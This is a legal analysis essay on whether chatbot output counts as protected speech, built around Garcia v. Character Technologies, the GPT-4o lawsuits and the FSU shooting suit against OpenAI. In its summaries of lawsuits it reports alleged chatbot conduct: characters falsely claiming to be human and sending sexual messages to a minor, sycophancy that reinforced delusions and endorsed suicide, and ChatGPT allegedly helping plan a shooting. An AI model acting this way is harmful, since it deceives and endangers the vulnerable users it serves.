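Another Florida federal case now involves the same argument. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in which her husband died, and that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

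### Who might be speaking

FIRE, EFF and CDT argued that Conway had overlooked the people who shape a chatbot's output.

The easiest case is a scripted line in a video game. A writer composes the line, and the game plays it when the player walks into a tavern. Although the writer will never know who hears it or when, the line meets even Garcia's test because a person meant to say something.

CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) extends this to ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members. Weizenbaum could not foresee every reply, since many quoted the user's words, but he wrote the rules that produced them. So unpredictability alone does not show that nobody is speaking. The makers of a language model are further removed from its replies, because they write neither the replies nor a rule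 for each one.

In the second example, a developer gives the chatbot written instructions. CDT and EFF point to X's chatbot, which brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They say that programmers had told it to emphasize the subject. If so, the programmers used the chatbot to spread their own message, even if they wrote none of the sentences users saw. That seems to be speech even on Garcia's view.

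Most instructions are vaguer, such as telling a chatbot to be warm and stay in character. CDT and EFF also count less direct choices, such as which texts to train on and which answers human reviewers should reward. EFF's example is reviewers rewarding answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change. FIRE compares such choices to those of parade organizers, whom the Supreme Court has allowed to decide which groups may march.

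But parade organizers know who is marching, while a developer does not see a reply before the user does. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also questions whether users would understand a filter against sexual conversation as a statement of anything. The expressive conduct test depends on whether an audience would understand a message in the conduct. The defendants could not avoid that test here by arguing that words are pure speech, because setting up a filter is an act.

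FIRE also found support in Garcia's own complaint, in which she blames the defendants' "deliberate programming decisions" for what the chatbot told her son. The more deliberate those decisions look, the easier it is to call the replies the company's expression. Garcia can still consistently blame the company's decisions and deny that the replies are its expression, because a negligence claim requires only carelessness, and a company can be careless about what its product will do without meaning to say anything through it.

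The third example is text that a chatbot drafts at a user's request. Suppose a woman asks for a letter opposing a new road, corrects it and sends it to her town council. She chose the position and adopted the words, so the letter is her speech, much as if a human assistant had drafted it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reaches the same conclusion even where the model distorts the user's original idea. Some chatbot output is therefore speech, so Garcia's argument can apply only to companion chatbots and others like them.

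CDT and EFF stretch the idea of user expression too far. They describe a journalist whose questions led Microsoft's chatbot to talk about its secret, destructive desires. CDT and EFF say the exchange reflected his wish to create speech with a particular meaning, even though the chatbot's answers astonished him. By that reasoning, a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot is partly the author of its replies, though inviting a reply does not mean he wanted to say what it contains.

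### Listening when nobody speaks

A companion chatbot's reply differs from all three examples because nobody wrote it, the developer may have had no message in mind, and the user is not using it to address anyone. If the reply is protected, the most likely reason is that the user has a right to read it.

CDT and EFF argue that the right to receive speech does not depend on whether the speaker has rights. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Americans had a right to receive the material, whether or not a foreign government had a right to send it. Volokh has made a similar point about the writings of dead people.

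The foreign propagandists and dead authors in these examples were all human. The cases therefore show that a speaker need not have First Amendment rights, but they do not show that speech can exist without a human speaker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that text does not become speech just because someone is reading it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds it unclear how a chatbot's words could be speech if they are not the chatbot's own.

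The best argument for protecting chatbot output is that governments could otherwise control what it says. FIRE asks whether officials could ban AI systems from criticizing them, or require answers about military history to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. Such an omission would leave a student who asked about the war less informed, whether or not a human had written the missing text. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues on similar grounds that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

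FIRE also points to defamation suits against AI companies. It argues that because defamation requires a false statement, chatbots cannot defame anyone if their output is not speech. That would be a problem for people who want to hold AI companies responsible. A court could avoid it by holding that a false sentence damages a reputation because of how readers understand it, whether or not anyone meant it. But the court would then have to explain why the reader's understanding is enough to create liability but not First Amendment protection.

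Scholars disagree about whether existing law protects chatbot output as speech and whether it should. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but thinks the doctrine risks no longer serving the First Amendment's democratic purposes. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) calls it paradoxical that output "produced without intent or accountability" might receive the strongest protection the law offers.

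CDT and EFF took no position on who should win *Garcia*. They wrote that a court that recognized chatbot output as speech would still have to decide how closely to examine restrictions on it, and that chatbots could still lead to liability.

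## Claims about design rather than words

In case the court decided that chatbot output is speech, Garcia's lawyers also argued that the suit was about how Character Technologies built its app, and that a company can owe damages for a dangerous design even if the First Amendment protects the words. TJLP describes its newer cases the same way. In its October 2026 announcement, it blamed ChatGPT's "design defects" for making users dependent on the chatbot.

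The design argument fits some features much better than others. A car maker can fix the brakes without changing what the radio plays, but a language model's design shows up mostly in the words it produces, so a complaint about the design may really be about the words.

### The features alleged in *Garcia*

In her order, Conway picked out four complaints about the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, it had no reporting mechanism, its characters had human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content.

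The claim about the missing age check is the easiest to judge without reading any messages, because a jury only needs to know who could sign up. An age check also leaves adults free to have whatever conversations they like. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists content-neutral age verification among the rules that courts would probably review under intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied that standard in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages.

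However, until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up, and Sewell Setzer was 14 when he joined. An age check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have had to show that the rating was too low, and the obvious evidence for that is what the characters said to children.

A jury can also see for itself whether an app has a reporting mechanism, but it is harder to prove that one would have helped. Sewell wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, so he was unlikely to report that character.

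The claim that users had no way to exclude indecent content is partly about design and partly about words. A setting that users can switch on restricts nobody else's conversations, which partly answers the company's argument about the rights of its other users. But a filter sorts messages by their content, and a jury would have to decide which ones it should have caught.

Human mannerisms are the hardest design features to separate from a chatbot's words. Garcia's examples include an ellipsis that made a character seem to be typing, which is part of the interface, but also stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which are part of the messages. Many characters also falsely insisted, when asked, that they were real people, and nobody can judge that claim without reading it.

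### The features of GPT-4o

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o was built for engagement, flatters its users and imitates human emotion. The seven complaints from November 2025 make similar allegations and also object to its persistent memory, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025).

Memory is the most mechanical of these features. The software keeps information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. A jury could decide whether the software should do that with a distressed user's secrets, but jurors would still hear how the replies used them.

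A company can measure engagement by counting hours and messages, without reading what was said. If internal records showed that OpenAI kept a feature because it lengthened conversations, despite warnings that it was unsafe, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence of a bad design decision. But novelists and television writers also try to hold people's attention, so that aim alone can't make a product defective.

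Sycophancy and imitated empathy depend almost entirely on the chatbot's words. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user has just said. For example, "You're right" is harmless after a correct sum but may be dangerous after a delusional claim. An engineer can reduce flattery by changing how the company trains the model. That is a design choice in the ordinary sense, but it works by changing the words the model produces.

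In a related allegation, the Raines say in their suit that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The allegation helps show that a safer design was feasible. It also implies that OpenAI should have cut off conversations because of their subject, the kind of restriction that worries free speech groups.

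The plaintiffs put the chatbot's words first, which does not make it easier to separate its design from its words. The *Carrier* complaint opens with "Trying Again Together", a title GPT-4o gave to its chats with Alice Carrier. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the harms alleged in the coordinated cases as reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and telling people how to hurt themselves, all of which ChatGPT would have done by writing messages.

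### Product or service

Character Technologies answered that Character.AI is a service, so strict product liability does not apply, and that the alleged harm came from what the messages said. The first argument would remove only the product claims, because a service provider can still be liable for negligence. The second supports a First Amendment defense to the whole suit.

Florida law did not settle whether an app is a product. The state's courts follow a standard legal summary, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which does not define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Garcia's lawyers objected to the company's "all or nothing" approach and said the app had features of both a product and a service.

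Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". She weighed three cases in particular.

*James v. Meow Media* (2002) favored the company. The plaintiffs said video games, films and internet material had led a consumer to kill people. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in such material are not products, even if the cassette that carries them is a product.

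In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas it conveyed.

In the third case, *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff sued a dating app over its choice not to use age detection tools and its practice of showing the nearest users first, rather than over users' messages. The age detection claim is close to Garcia's argument about age checks, but the ruling is a weak precedent because it was a recommendation that the trial judge never adopted. The parties ended the case after Grindr objected.

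Courts elsewhere have split over social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether features such as the recommendation algorithm might be products. Later that year, the federal judge handling the social media addiction suits in California allowed product claims over particular platform functions. Lawyers on both sides of the San Francisco cases will probably cite these decisions.

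Conway reasoned that even if the conversations were what hurt Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is the weakest part of her reasoning on the product claims. A bookshop that sells a violent novel to a child makes the reading possible, but if the novel upsets the child, the cause is still its content. The Lyft driver could have been distracted by a screen full of nonsense. But when Sewell asked in his last exchange what would happen if he came home right now, the character begged him to, and it is hard to explain the danger of that reply without referring to its meaning.

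Garcia's best answer is probably her allegation of addiction. An app's design can addict a teenager even if every message in it is harmless, so the addiction resembles the Lyft crash more closely than her son's death does.

Conway's limit applies only to the product claims. She let the negligence claim proceed on the separate ground that the defendants had released an app with foreseeable risks they could control. If a court later held that the output was protected speech, the plaintiffs would need a similar way to separate the negligence claim from the content of the messages.

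### Bambauer's reading

Jane Bambauer, a University of Florida law professor who works on free speech and tort law, wrote about the order the day after it came out in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a post on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog. She wrote that the product passage "seems correct" and that Conway had avoided the First Amendment defenses media companies usually raise in design cases by confining the product claims to matters such as age checks and content controls.

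Bambauer was much more critical of Conway's refusal to call the output speech, and she used the product passage against it. Conway had written there of "expressions within the app", and Bambauer argued that even Conway could not write her opinion without treating the output as expression. The observation is clever but gives the argument little support, because Conway's phrase closely follows the wording of *Brookes*, which she had just quoted, and she may only have been restating that case's rule.

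Bambauer's endorsement is more useful to TJLP because she thinks chatbot output is speech. But if Conway's line is right, the plaintiffs may keep their claims about the age check and lose those about sycophancy, which is central to the OpenAI suits. Even so, Bambauer does not think speech protection should defeat every claim about a chatbot's words. In an earlier article that Jotwell reviewed, she argued that free speech law covers AI output but does not give companies absolute immunity from negligence suits.

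### Speech that the First Amendment does not protect

In the Bloomberg Government article on chatbot suits, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, and Matthew Bergman, TJLP's frequent co-counsel, make a separate argument that some speech is unprotected. A plaintiff who relies on this argument can concede that the output is speech and that the suit is about its content. Eugene Volokh thinks AI output is probably protected, but he writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that established exceptions such as defamation still apply.

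It is hard to find a First Amendment exception that fits these cases. Defamation covers people harmed by what a chatbot said about them, but TJLP's clients were harmed by what it said to them, a distinction *The Listener's First Amendment* rightly draws. Incitement is also hard to apply, because it requires an intention to produce imminent lawless action and suicide is generally not a crime.

Garcia's claim about the sexual messages was more promising. She alleged that the defendants had violated a Florida law against intentionally simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. Conway let this claim proceed, noting that neither side had offered more than conclusory statements about whether the conversations counted as simulated sexual activity.

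Claims based on encouraging suicide are less certain to survive a First Amendment defense. The suits against OpenAI include claims of assisted suicide, and TJLP's latest suits also allege deliberate encouragement. In 2014, in the case of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide violated the First Amendment, but it upheld the ban on assisting suicide. California courts do not have to follow that decision, but OpenAI could cite it against any claim based on encouragement alone.

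Plaintiffs can also sue over what a company says about its product, since misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection. According to Bernard and Hendrix, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI mainly on this basis in October 2026, alleging that it had made unfounded claims of safety. TJLP also brings deception claims, which avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot speaks because OpenAI's own staff wrote the advertising. But a family has to show that it relied on the advertising or that the advertising otherwise contributed to the injury.

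### Whether each side is consistent

TJLP's side says that chatbot output is the company's own creation under Section 230 but nobody's expression under the First Amendment. These positions are consistent because a company can create a text without meaning to say anything through it.

Suppose a bakery has a machine that assembles fortune-cookie messages at random from a list of words, and a customer opens a cookie to find an instruction to drink bleach. The bakery created the message, since nobody else did, but no one there meant to tell her that. A court could hold the bakery responsible for the message without finding that it had expressed an opinion about bleach.

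A language model is less random than that machine, and critics focus on this difference. The plaintiffs want to show that the company shaped the harmful part of a reply, in order to defeat the Section 230 defense. They also want records of employees choosing a warmer or more flattering style, to support their design claims. But those records would also strengthen FIRE's argument that the replies express the company's choices.

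The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI chose the chatbot's agreeable style to keep customers and had no message in mind. But Bambauer writes that a superhero film is still speech even if the studio chose everything in it to maximize profit. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI's choice was too general, because someone who decides that a chatbot should be agreeable has not decided to tell a particular man that his delusion is true.

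The claims that depend on intention are more awkward for the plaintiffs. The Florida law that Garcia invoked applies to a person who "intentionally" simulates sexual activity, and TJLP now accuses OpenAI of deliberately encouraging suicide. If nobody intends what a chatbot says, it is hard to see who had the required intention. The plaintiffs could point to executives who knew what the model was likely to say and released it anyway, but knowing about a risk does not always count as intending the result. American courts allow alternative theories, so the plaintiffs can make both arguments, though a jury may not find both convincing.

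If OpenAI says that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own speech, it comes close to admitting that nobody else provided them, which would undercut a Section 230 defense. TikTok faced this problem in 2024 in a suit over a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the claims based on them.

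The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, argues that output is speech because "the expressive input is human all the way down", from the training data to the safety policies. It also argues that companies that make models are generally not content providers. But most of the people who set those policies work for the companies. The two positions are compatible only if a person can put expression into a reply without being even partly responsible for creating it, or if courts read "responsible" narrowly, as they do when they ask whether a service materially contributed to the unlawful part.

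Listeners' rights offer a way around this. Character Technologies relied on them without saying whose words its users were receiving, so it could still have argued later that the words came from users or from the people who wrote the training data. The drawback was that Conway wanted to know what made the output expressive, and the obvious answer would have been that someone at the company was expressing something. To use Section 230, a company eventually has to name another content provider, even if it can avoid naming a speaker under the First Amendment.

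### First Amendment filings in the OpenAI cases

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment in the coordinated San Francisco cases. There is also no public sign of a demurrer raising the issue since the San Francisco Superior Court paused such challenges in February.

The argument is further along in a federal suit in Tallahassee over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. TJLP does not appear to be counsel in the case. Bakari Sellers was among the lawyers who announced the suit, according to *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026).

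The complaint alleges that the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that the widow wants guardrails that would alert someone when police may need to investigate. This demand is easier to separate from ChatGPT's speech than a complaint about flattery, because an alert would respond to what the user typed and OpenAI could add one without changing the chatbot's replies.

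OpenAI moved to dismiss in September. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

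An appeal from the court in Tallahassee would go to the Eleventh Circuit, as an appeal in *Garcia* would have.
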